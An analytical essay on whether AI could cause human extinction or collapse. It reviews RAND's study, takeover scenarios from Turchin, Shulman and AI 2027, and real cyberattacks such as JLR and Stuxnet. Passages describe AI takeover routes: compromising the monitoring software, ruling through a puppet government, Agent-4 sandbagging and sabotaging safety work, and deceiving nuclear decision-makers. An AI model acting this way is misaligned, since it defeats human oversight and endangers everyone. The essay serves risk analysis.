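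The RAND study found nuclear weapons to be the least likely route to extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists the three ways the team thought AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, using propaganda about an enemy or forged technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. In Scientific American, Vermeer explained that bombs dropped on the most fuel-rich places on Earth would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

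The team couldn't determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause human extinction, but couldn't rule it out. Extinction would be hard to cause because even an extremely lethal disease could leave many survivors. If a disease infected all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, about 820,000 would survive. To leave only 4,000, which Vermeer estimates might still be enough to revive the species, it would have to kill 99.99995%, or all but about one person in two million.

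That calculation assumes everybody catches the disease. If 1% of people isolated themselves in time, 82 million would survive whatever the death rate. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, so the isolated communities were the main obstacle. An AI would have to find and kill them after the pandemic had killed the people who maintained its hardware. The team concluded that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

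In the climate scenario, carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough to cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But far more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The study called this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of its own hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on a huge scale and hide the output from international monitors, and an AI's intelligence alone wouldn't make either task easy.

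These scenarios explain the team's four requirements for an AI that could cause extinction. First, it would need extinction as its objective, because none of the disasters could kill everyone by accident. Second, it would need control of physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers, to create the threat. Third, it would have to persuade people and avoid detection, because the preparations would take a long time. Fourth, it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still need to find survivors after society collapsed.

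Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four capabilities would fail. They also thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Lee and AI Impacts say an AI would lack two of them, control of physical systems and survival without maintainers, so the three arguments support each other on extinction.

The study also includes the caveat that looking at the threats one at a time may understate the danger. A pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. And a small, impoverished population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

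### What RAND's question leaves out

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to human survival, published a critical reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The reply first objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods that people already know about. This is fair, because finding no certain route among three isn't evidence that there are no others. But the objection would apply equally to any list of methods, and the Observatory doesn't propose a fourth.

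Its main objection to the RAND team's analysis is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and as slowly as it liked. On this view, the RAND team should have measured how hard it would be to take control, not how hard it would be to kill everyone.

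The Observatory is right that conquest usually takes far fewer deaths than extermination. But when the Dutch surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, they had reason to believe the threat, because the German army had already invaded and its air force could bomb another city. An AI without any equivalent would have to make people believe in a force it didn't have, or get control of someone else's. The occupation also ended after five years, when other armies defeated Germany, so it wasn't irreversible.

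The Observatory also complains that the study treats generally capable robots as necessary for a pandemic, when an AI could hire people. This seems partly mistaken, because in the passages that The Sociable quotes, the study says an AI would need either human assistance or capable robots to act physically. Hired people might well release a pathogen without knowing what it was, but they would be much less useful afterwards, when the AI had to reach the last isolated communities and most of its helpers were dead or in hiding.

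The Observatory does approve of the study's focus on what AI could do rather than what it would want. It also found the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article about it. The report describes two of the three nuclear routes, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. It doesn't call them existential, but only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

Much of the dispute comes from the question the RAND team chose. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Vermeer said explicitly that collapse was "not enough" for his purposes. A plague that killed more than 8 billion people but left 820,000 survivors would not meet his standard.

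The requirements are very different for outcomes less extreme than extinction. An AI could help start a nuclear war without aiming for extinction, since a bad decision or a forged warning might be enough. It wouldn't have to survive the war or hunt down anyone who did. It would still need access to the weapons or influence over the people who control them. According to the study, an AI that seized control without permission would probably do so through computer connections rather than by physical means. This would be a digital-only threat, with consequences well beyond a lasting collapse of essential services. The study doesn't estimate how likely this is.

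RAND has also looked at less extreme crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reports on exercises built around a "robot insurgency". The participants' priorities included making critical infrastructure more resilient and having a detailed response plan before the crisis began.

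## The view that control could come first and machines later

An AI that still needed engineers might try to rule them instead of killing them, and the arguments about physical limits don't rule this out. In several detailed takeover scenarios, an AI gains power while people still run its power stations and make its chips, and the robots come later. Proponents of these scenarios accept much of what Lee and AI Impacts say about an AI's need for human labor, but deny that it would have to replace that labor before it could take control.

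In January 2026, Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep "robust control" while depending on people for key physical tasks. She therefore thinks safeguards shouldn't wait until AI is self-sufficient. She didn't describe how that control would work or what would make it robust. If power station workers could end an AI's rule by walking out, it wouldn't be a takeover. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the workers wouldn't walk out or why a walkout would fail.

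An AI might gain control without people knowing anything was wrong. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people supervise an AI with software, including the programs that train and monitor it. An AI that broke into the computers running those programs could control what they reported. Its developers, seeing no problem, would keep building chip factories and robots until an automated army ignored an order. Shulman accepts that people could still physically destroy the servers, but only until the AI either no longer depended on humans or controlled human society. On his account, political control could therefore protect an AI that had no machines of its own.

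### One country first

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, asks whether an AI could kill everyone even if microscopic self-copying machines and a vastly superhuman intellect were both impossible. He thinks many people dismiss AI risk because they doubt that either will ever exist. In his scenario, the AI takes power in one country, builds a large robotic industry there, and then uses force against the rest of the world.

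Turchin suggests that the AI might take the first step by advising a politician who wins an election and then governs as its puppet, by running a system of electronic government, or by staging a military coup. He doubts that any government would put an AI directly in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who look after them are very cautious and afraid of hacking. But an AI that secretly ruled a nuclear-armed country would get access to the weapons anyway. It would start with one country because a method that works in North Korea wouldn't work in the United States, and it would struggle to coordinate takeovers in many countries at once.

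This step assumes that the AI is very good at politics without being superintelligent, and that the puppet president stays obedient. A president who has won office with an AI's help commands the police and the army, and could send them to the data centre. The AI would need a continuing hold over the president, such as blackmail or being indispensable, and would have to keep the arrangement secret from the rest of the government.

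In the second step, robots build more robots. Turchin expects some of them to be humanoid so that they can operate machinery designed for people. He thinks chip factories would be the main difficulty and guesses that the build-up might take about a year. The robotic industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, with enough hidden data centres and independent robots to survive any retaliation. Much of it would probably be underground. Turchin admits that hiding it could be difficult, and that the AI's country would be most vulnerable to foreign attack during this period.

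A year looks much too short. Even in a scenario described below, where the managers are superintelligent, a robot economy working alone takes about a year to double. At that rate, a country with 3% of world output would need about five years to match today's world economy, and the United States, with about a quarter, would need two. Turchin's AI would be less intelligent than those managers, and it would have to keep the largest construction project in history secret.

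Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs to keep growing, as Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Chip production depends on steps carried out in many countries, so a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate them. Other countries could also copy or steal its inventions. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country (the United States or China) could probably outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government might manage such coordination, and an AI ruling through a puppet presumably might too.

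Forethought sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily, the danger that worries Turchin most at this stage. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Other governments would probably do one or the other if they knew what the factories were for, so Turchin's second step depends on the secrecy that he himself doubts.

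The third step is an attack with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones. The second step would have to be complete by then, because the AI would need to survive retaliation and the loss of every human worker, including those in its own country. The drones would kill any survivors, who were the main obstacle in RAND's pandemic scenario.

Turchin writes that an AI could rule the world without robots and without killing people, "just by enslaving them". In his account, an AI would need robots for a world without people, but it could take power before it had them.

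### Robots that people want to build

In AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, the AI doesn't need to hide its factories. People build them willingly because robots make money and governments want weapons. The scenario follows a fictional American company and has two endings. In one, the company races against a Chinese rival and AI takes over.

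By December 2027 in that ending, hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-5 work together and advise senior officials and military leaders. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it instead gains influence by giving excellent advice and trading favours. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

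In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where an AI plans the factories and most regulations don't apply. This answers Lee's objection about permits and curious local officials, because the government wants the factories too. Investors contribute trillions of dollars. People who lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high salaries, and Agent-5 uses their phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct every detail of the construction. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

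The American and Chinese AIs then agree to merge into a single successor, which humans believe will serve both countries. It waits until mid-2030, when it no longer needs people, then kills most of them within hours with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the few survivors.

The order of events matters more here than the dates. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. The robot zones come the next year, so people lose control while they are still doing nearly all the physical work.

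The economic motive is plausible if the robots are good enough. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. The robot would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks, or in twelve if it did half as much work. But a robot that wore out after four weeks would never earn back its price, and Lee's main worry about humanoid robots is how often they would need repair.

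The speed is harder to believe. Kokotajlo and his colleagues cite the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and they expect superintelligent managers to work faster. On Lee's much slower timetable for humanoid robots, an AI could still gain control first, but it would then depend on people for many years instead of two or three. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, says that until robots are available, superintelligent AIs could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

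### Waiting, or living off the stockpile

People who hold this view can accept AI Impacts' argument that an AI which killed its maintainers would destroy itself, and treat it as a reason for the AI to wait. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes the same point by observing that an AI in lasting control would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans.

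In a bolder version of the reply, the AI could attack before it can make its own chips, as long as it was confident that it could secure them later. If everyone died, the AI would have every chip and spare part that people left behind. It could disconnect homes and offices from the grid and use their share of the electricity, so the remaining fuel would last longer. Waiting would also be dangerous, because people might discover the plan or another company might launch an AI with different goals. An AI that thought those dangers were greater than the risk of running out of supplies might attack well before it was self-sufficient.

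But the AI would need enough working robots from the first day to keep some power stations and data centres running, and it would have to learn chipmaking before its supplies ran out. Cotra and Lee debated what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that AI systems might already have learned the work on the job, or might be able to learn it quickly by experiment. If they had learned it on the job, though, people would have been teaching them for years, so the AI would have waited that long before taking control.

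### Whether dependence gives people a veto

The main objection to the waiting strategy is that it gives people time to notice and a way to resist. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI bent on extinction would have to hide its actions long enough to succeed. If it needed human workers for twenty years, it would have to hide its intentions from them for that long, or make sure they couldn't do much to stop it.

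In AI 2027, researchers find signs that Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, is sabotaging safety work several months before the robot zones open. When they add random noise to its processing, it gets better at some of the tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. A whistleblower gives the story to the New York Times, and Congress issues subpoenas. A committee of company and government representatives then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company is only two months behind. In the other ending, which branches off at this decision, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

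Kokotajlo and his colleagues imagine people finding good evidence that an AI is dangerous, arguing about it and narrowly making the wrong choice. This supports the objection in part, since detection gives people a real chance to stop the AI. But that chance comes early, while the company can still go back to an older model, and it depends on a decision about software rather than on persuading power station workers to strike.

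Refusing to work for an AI gets harder as more people rely on it. Suppose the staff of a country's power stations discover that an AI is secretly running their government. The AI can replace one engineer who resigns. If they all stop work, its servers lose power, but so do hospitals, water pumps and the engineers' own homes. In the first year, the country could probably go back to its old methods. After ten years, the AI might have designed most of the equipment, and few people would remember how to manage without its help. A long wait also builds trust, as in AI 2027, where every week without any sign of treachery makes people more confident that the AI is safe.

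Lee thinks a society in which people are told what to do through an earpiece could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace them, but he doubts that people would accept it. His doubt is reasonable if the workers know that an AI rules them. The workers in AI 2027 are well paid and believe that their elected government is in charge, so they have little reason to rebel. An AI that ruled openly would need some other way to keep them working.

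The human workers' bargaining power also depends on how easily the AI could replace them, which depends on whether the work takes specialist skills or only a willingness to follow instructions. Cotra thinks that if an AI population needed only a few thousand people, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure how irreplaceable the remaining workers are. People might then hold back from a strike that would have worked, or the AI might turn on them while it still needed them.

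Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to escape its dependence on people quickly. Lee expects the dependence to last for decades and thinks it would protect us. Someone who holds the middle view can accept Lee's timetable for robots and still expect a takeover, because workers who don't know what they are part of, or can't afford to stop, have little power to prevent it. Better forecasts about robots wouldn't settle that disagreement. It would help more to know whether a bank, a hospital or an army that had relied on AI for several years could still operate for a month with it switched off.

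## How much damage can disruption of the online economy and logistics do?

In September 2025, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), one of Britain's largest manufacturers, shut down its computer systems after hackers broke into them, and its factories stopped for about five weeks. The hackers were people, but an AI with the same access could have done the same thing, so the case gives a fair idea of how much damage a digital-only attack can do without breaking machines. It is harder to judge whether a more persistent attacker could do far worse, because most attackers on record stopped early.

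### How software stops goods

Suppose a car factory needs a batch of door seals. It sends an electronic order to the supplier, whose software schedules the work and prints the labels. A haulage company's software assigns a lorry. If the seals cross a border, somebody files a customs declaration online, and the lorry waits until the authorities clear it. A scanner at the factory gate records the delivery, so the factory knows the seals have arrived and can pay the invoice. Without these systems, a lorry could still carry the seals across the country, but nobody would know where to send them, whether they had arrived or who owed money for them.

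Many manufacturers also work "just in time", with parts arriving a few hours or days before the factory uses them. This saves a lot of storage but leaves few spare parts when something goes wrong. A factory that runs out of one part has to stop, and its suppliers then have nowhere to put their parts and nobody to bill for them.

Online disruption can make firms run out of cash as well as stock. A supplier still has to pay wages at the end of the month if broken accounts software stops its customer from paying, and a small firm may only have enough money for a few weeks. So a business with working machines and plenty of orders can go bankrupt because another company's computers failed.

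Food companies have the same weakness. *Counting the economic cost*, a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's, gives the example of KP Snacks, a British crisp maker hit by ransomware, software that locks a company's files until it pays. The company could presumably still make crisps, but in January 2022 it warned retailers that it couldn't safely process orders for at least two months.

Firms usually fall back on doing the work by hand. Staff take orders by telephone, write delivery notes on paper and keep track of stock in a spreadsheet. This works fairly well for a firm that handles a few kinds of goods in large quantities, but badly in a car plant, where thousands of different parts have to arrive in the right order. It also depends on people who know how the job was done before the software existed, and there are fewer of them every year.

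### Five weeks at Jaguar Land Rover

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) came in late August. According to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*, it forced JLR to shut down its internal systems and suspend production at its main British plants. Its factories abroad stopped too. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* linked the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose hacker collective.

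JLR restored billing and spare parts before car production, which makes sense because a factory can't restart if its suppliers have gone under. On 23 September, the company extended the pause in production to 1 October while its teams worked around the clock with outside specialists, the police and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). Two days later, it reported that it had restored much of its invoicing capacity and was clearing a backlog of payments to suppliers. The centre that supplies spare parts to dealers' warehouses worldwide was also returning to full operation. On 29 September, JLR announced that some manufacturing would resume within days.

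The best-known estimate of the damage from the JLR hack comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that measures the financial impact of cyber incidents. The CMC put the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*). Its modelled range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and it counted more than 5,000 affected British organisations (Daily Excelsior, *Tata Motors JLR cyber-hack worst in UK history that hit 5,000 firms*). It rated the attack Category 3 on its five-point scale, which means a loss of £1 billion to £5 billion (NFDA, *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact*, 2025).

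Most of that cost came from lost manufacturing output at JLR and its suppliers. The CMC assumed losses of about £108 million a week during the halt, plus £50 million to £150 million for rebuilding the computer systems. Five weeks at that rate comes to only £540 million, so the total depends heavily on the CMC's other assumptions, including those about other firms and the slow return to normal. BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts* reported that the CMC didn't expect a full recovery until January 2026.

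The £1.9 billion figure is a fairly rough estimate. Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025) notes that the CMC used public data on finances, sales and suppliers, without confirmed operating data from JLR. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reports that other analysts put losses during the shutdown at around £50 million a week, which is less than half the CMC's weekly figure. The insurance industry funds the CMC, as teiss reported, and insurers have an interest in people taking cyber risk seriously. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* praised the CMC's reports as transparent and impartial, while noting the CMC's short track record.

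Some of the lost production was only delayed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *'UK's Most Damaging Cyber Event'* reported a suggestion from within the industry that JLR could run at 120% of its previous capacity for three months, which would make up about two and a half of the five lost weeks. But this wouldn't bring back a supplier that had already gone bankrupt, and Martin's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* reported that the shutdown threatened to bankrupt firms in the supply chain. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, and JLR set up a scheme to give some suppliers cash in advance.

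The crisis ended because technicians fixed the software, and the state and the banks kept the suppliers in business until it was working again. That support depended on the rest of the financial system being unaffected.

The £1.9 billion loss from the JLR attack was about 0.06% of Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion, or what the economy produces in five or six hours. Even if the whole loss had fallen in a single quarter, it would have been about 0.25% of that quarter's output. That is enough to notice, and Computer Weekly later wrote that the attack materially affected Britain's GDP. But the consultancy KPMG estimated, in research published by the UK Government, that significant cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. That is more than seven times the JLR loss, and the country already absorbs it without most people noticing.

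### Other recorded failures

In April 2025, a few months before the JLR attack, hackers hit two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports that the CMC estimated the cost at £270 million to £440 million. Marks & Spencer's online services were down for two months. The CMC called the event "narrow and deep" because it badly hurt two companies and the firms that dealt with them. National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* reports that the CMC contrasted it with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, a "shallow and broad" event in which many businesses each suffered a little.

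The security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent out a faulty update that hit airlines, banks and hospitals, among others. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but many crashed computers couldn't receive the correction, so technicians had to fix them in person. Restoring nearly all of them took more than a week. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

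NotPetya, released in June 2017, is the clearest case of software built to destroy data rather than to make money. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers hid the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, or about 0.01% of the world's output that year. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its chairman said it handled only 20% less cargo during that time because staff did the work by hand.

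Maersk's experience is the best evidence that companies can fall back on manual work when their computer systems fail, but standard shipping containers are unusually easy to handle without software because a crane can lift them whatever is inside. By contrast, Jaguar Land Rover produced no cars for five weeks after a cyberattack.

Fuel seems a more alarming target than cars. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The pipeline itself was undamaged, but the company closed it as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted it after five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry.

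People have died in these events, though rarely. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The financial estimates don't include this kind of harm.

At JLR, Colonial Pipeline and the Australian ports that closed in 2023, the operators halted their own business by shutting down or disconnecting systems they no longer trusted. This is usually sensible, but it means that an intruder can stop fuel deliveries without disabling the pipeline, just by making the owner unsure which systems the intruder has accessed.

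### Larger losses, so far only on paper

Only models give much bigger figures. In a scenario that Lloyd's (2023) produced with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, hackers attack a major payments system that the financial industry relies on. The targets lose business and pay for repairs, other industries can't pay or collect money, and consumers lose confidence. Lloyd's put the loss to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. It describes the scenario as hypothetical but plausible.

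Lloyd's figure of $3.5 trillion is an average over three versions of the attack, weighted by probability. The mildest version costs $2.2 trillion and has a probability of 3.32%. The middle version has a probability of 0.50% and, working backwards from the average, must cost roughly $9 trillion. The worst costs $16 trillion and has a probability of 0.12%. The chance that some version happens is 3.94%, and the mildest accounts for 84% of that chance, so the average is much closer to $2.2 trillion than to $16 trillion. Multiplying $3.5 trillion by 3.94% gives the expected loss that Lloyd's reports, about $140 billion.

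The probabilities are a little confusing. Lloyd's says they cover the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a one-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening in any five years, nearly five times the published figure. Lloyd's also acknowledges that there is little data for estimating them, because so few comparable attacks have happened.

Lloyd's also suggests that such an attack would be hard to carry out. Most payment companies run their own software and have few components in common, and strict rules keep card payments, data storage and lending between banks separate. An attacker would have to be extremely sophisticated to bring them all down. Even if one did, Lloyd's expects the world economy to recover fully by the third year.

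Lloyd's has a commercial interest here, since its members sell more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance. But it has published a similar scenario for a human pandemic, with the same partner and the same measure of loss, and comparing the two is more informative than either figure alone. Lloyd's (2024) put the average cost of the pandemic at $13.6 trillion over five years, almost four times as much as the payments attack. The worst pandemic would cost $41.7 trillion, which Lloyd's equates to 6.4% of global GDP. That implies world output of about $650 trillion over five years, so the average payments attack would cost around 0.5% of world output. The worst payments attack would cost slightly more than the average pandemic.

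These figures measure only economic output. A pandemic is worse than a payments failure that reduces output by the same amount, because it also kills many more people directly.

Neither scenario involves an AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, does try to estimate the cost of what AI systems might do. It draws on a review of 130 works, which yielded 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate, and four of those ended in extinction. The playbook gives no probabilities for any of the scenarios.

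Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux describe the scenario most relevant to this question. In it, companies and government agencies across the United States adopt an AI to protect their networks. The AI never intends any harm, but it comes to treat human delays as a security risk, so it locks out administrators and treats attempts to shut it down as attacks. Ports and hospitals slow drastically. Recovery is slow because the AI survives in backups and in firmware (the software built into a device's hardware).

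Stix and her colleagues estimate that this would cost $13.3 trillion, or nearly half of a year's American output. That is the midpoint of a range they base on two hurricanes. For the upper end, they take Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87% of the island's annual output. The same share of American output would be $25.4 trillion. For the lower end, they imagine Hurricane Sandy hitting the whole country as hard as it hit New York and New Jersey in 2012, which gives $1.28 trillion.

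The hurricane comparison probably makes the upper end much too high. Much of the $90 billion was the cost of replacing houses and power lines, which faulty software doesn't knock down. The midpoint also means little, because the upper end is twenty times the lower. The lower figure, about 4% of a year's American output, looks more reasonable for an attack that destroys no property, although Sandy destroyed a lot of property too.

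Stix and colleagues estimate the cost of three other scenarios that involve disruption or theft. They estimate $3 billion for an AI that steals money to bribe people. For three months in which 5 to 15% of American and European electricity demand goes unmet, they estimate $2.26 trillion. (The lower bound for this appears as $0.82 billion, but their inputs give $820 billion.) For decades of economic dislocation, they estimate $16.7 trillion. This assumes a 15% fall in world output, as in the first three years of the Great Depression, and they call that conservative.

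Their method can't distinguish costly disruption from lasting collapse because it uses the same sum of money to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. Their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, starts at about $1.4 billion and includes a pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity. The Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) attack would also qualify on cost if an AI had carried it out.

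| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | Approximate share of output |
|---|---|---|
| JLR attack, 2025 | £1.9 billion | 0.06% of one year, Britain |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | 0.01% of one year, world |
| Payments attack, average (Lloyd's) | $3.5 trillion | 0.5% of five years, world |
| Payments attack, worst (Lloyd's) | $16 trillion | 2.5% of five years, world |
| Pandemic, average (Lloyd's) | $13.6 trillion | 2.1% of five years, world |
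| Digital paralysis of the US (Stix and colleagues) | $1.28–25.4 trillion | 4–87% of one year, US |

### Would a persistent attacker do far worse?

The recorded losses may be small because the attackers had limited aims. A criminal who demands a ransom, for example, needs the victim to survive long enough to pay it and has no reason to continue the attack afterwards. An AI trying to cripple a country could attack many sectors at once, then disrupt repairs by deleting backups, breaking into rebuilt systems or impersonating technicians. It could also quietly alter records, which may be worse than deleting them because nobody would know which ones to trust.

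Help would also run short. According to *UK faces four major cyberattacks weekly* (Cueto, 2025), Britain recorded 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in a year, 18 of them serious enough to need a coordinated government response. Those 18 averaged about one every three weeks. Eighteen in one week would be much harder to handle, and a loan guarantee wouldn't save many suppliers if the banks were down too.

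Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, imagined a hostile state attacking 20 or 30 British companies of JLR's size and importance at once. He told Infosecurity Magazine that if the targets included providers of essential services, the country could be left without water or electricity for some time. If each company lost as much as JLR did, the losses would total £38 billion to £57 billion, or 1.3 to 1.9% of Britain's annual output.

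That sum overstates the damage in some ways and understates it in others. JLR makes about 4% of Britain's goods exports, so 25 exporters of its size would account for all of them, and Britain doesn't have that many. The sum also counts the same lost work more than once when a supplier serves several of the companies. On the other hand, it assumes that every company recovers as fast as JLR did, with the same specialists and a working banking system. Disrupting a water company would also do far more harm than its share of output suggests.

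Defenders have several advantages too. They can use AI to find and fix weaknesses, and NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* describes the newest models as useful to both sides. Companies run different software, so an attacker must redo much of the work for each one. A large attack also puts everyone else on guard. Ukraine has already faced persistent attackers who were indifferent to money. It suffered NotPetya and then, in January 2022, WhisperGate, another program that wiped data, but its government and economy kept working, even during a full-scale war.

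The damage depends a lot on whether people can rebuild systems where the attacker can't reach them. Technicians can disconnect a network, wipe the machines and reinstall everything from clean copies, and an AI with only an internet connection can't interfere. But a disconnected company can't take orders or pay suppliers electronically, so it eventually has to reconnect, and an attacker could wait until it does. The company would need either to fix the vulnerability before reconnecting or to work by hand for months, and few large firms have shown that they can work by hand for that long.

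Lost output is a poor guide to whether a society would collapse. Britain's output fell by about a fifth in April 2020, when the government closed much of the economy because of Covid, but people still had food, electricity and working banks because the government had chosen to keep those services going. An attacker would try to stop them, and could do more harm by stopping food deliveries for a month than by stopping car production for a year.

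On this evidence, an AI as capable as the best human hackers could cause costly disruption without any physical capability, and losses of one or two percent of a country's annual output seem possible. Nobody has yet caused a lasting collapse by corrupting data alone. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) could resume production once its software worked because it still had its factories. The Cyber Monitoring Centre warned that JLR's losses could be higher if the attack had significantly affected its operational technology, including its industrial control systems.

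## Could an AI damage physical systems through machines already connected?

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover halted its software, but an attack that wrecked its machines wouldn't have needed a robot either. Software already opens circuit breakers in substations, turns valves in refineries and applies the brakes on some trains, so an intruder who controls the software can move the equipment. This still counts as a digital-only threat, but it causes physical damage that restoring a backup can't repair.

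An attacker might even cause physical harm by changing data alone. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), fast16, a sabotage program whose main parts date from 2005, secretly falsified the results of engineering simulations, including calculations used for nuclear explosives. The program didn't control any machinery, but engineers who trusted the false results could have built the errors into their designs.

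### What stands between an intruder and a machine

An industrial control system works in a loop. Sensors measure something, such as the water level in a tank, and send the reading to a controller, which is a small, rugged computer. The controller compares the reading with a target level, sends a command to a pump or valve, and reads the sensor again. Operators in a control room watch the readings on a screen and can change the target or take manual control.

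Several things make it hard for an intruder to damage the plant through that loop. Companies usually keep the control network separate from the office network and the internet. Many machines have protection that doesn't depend on the controller. For example, a relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes its spring, whatever the software commands. Staff can often run the equipment by hand if they stop trusting the computers.

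None of these barriers is complete. Companies open connections into the control network so that engineers can work remotely, and many modern safety devices are themselves computers. In 2017, intruders got into the safety computers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely, but those computers were supposed to be its last line of defence.

The attacker also has to know what would break the machine. Help Net Security argues that this knowledge is the scarcest requirement, since sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years. Only someone who understands refrigeration would know which command would destroy a particular compressor.

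### What attackers have broken so far

Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of software wrecking machinery. It targeted a plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium. Most accounts attribute the program to the United States and Israel, which spent years working on the attack on this one site.

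The two attacks on Ukraine's grid affected far more people but did less damage to equipment. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand, but the companies needed months to get their remote controls fully working again. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also hoped to do lasting damage to equipment but failed.

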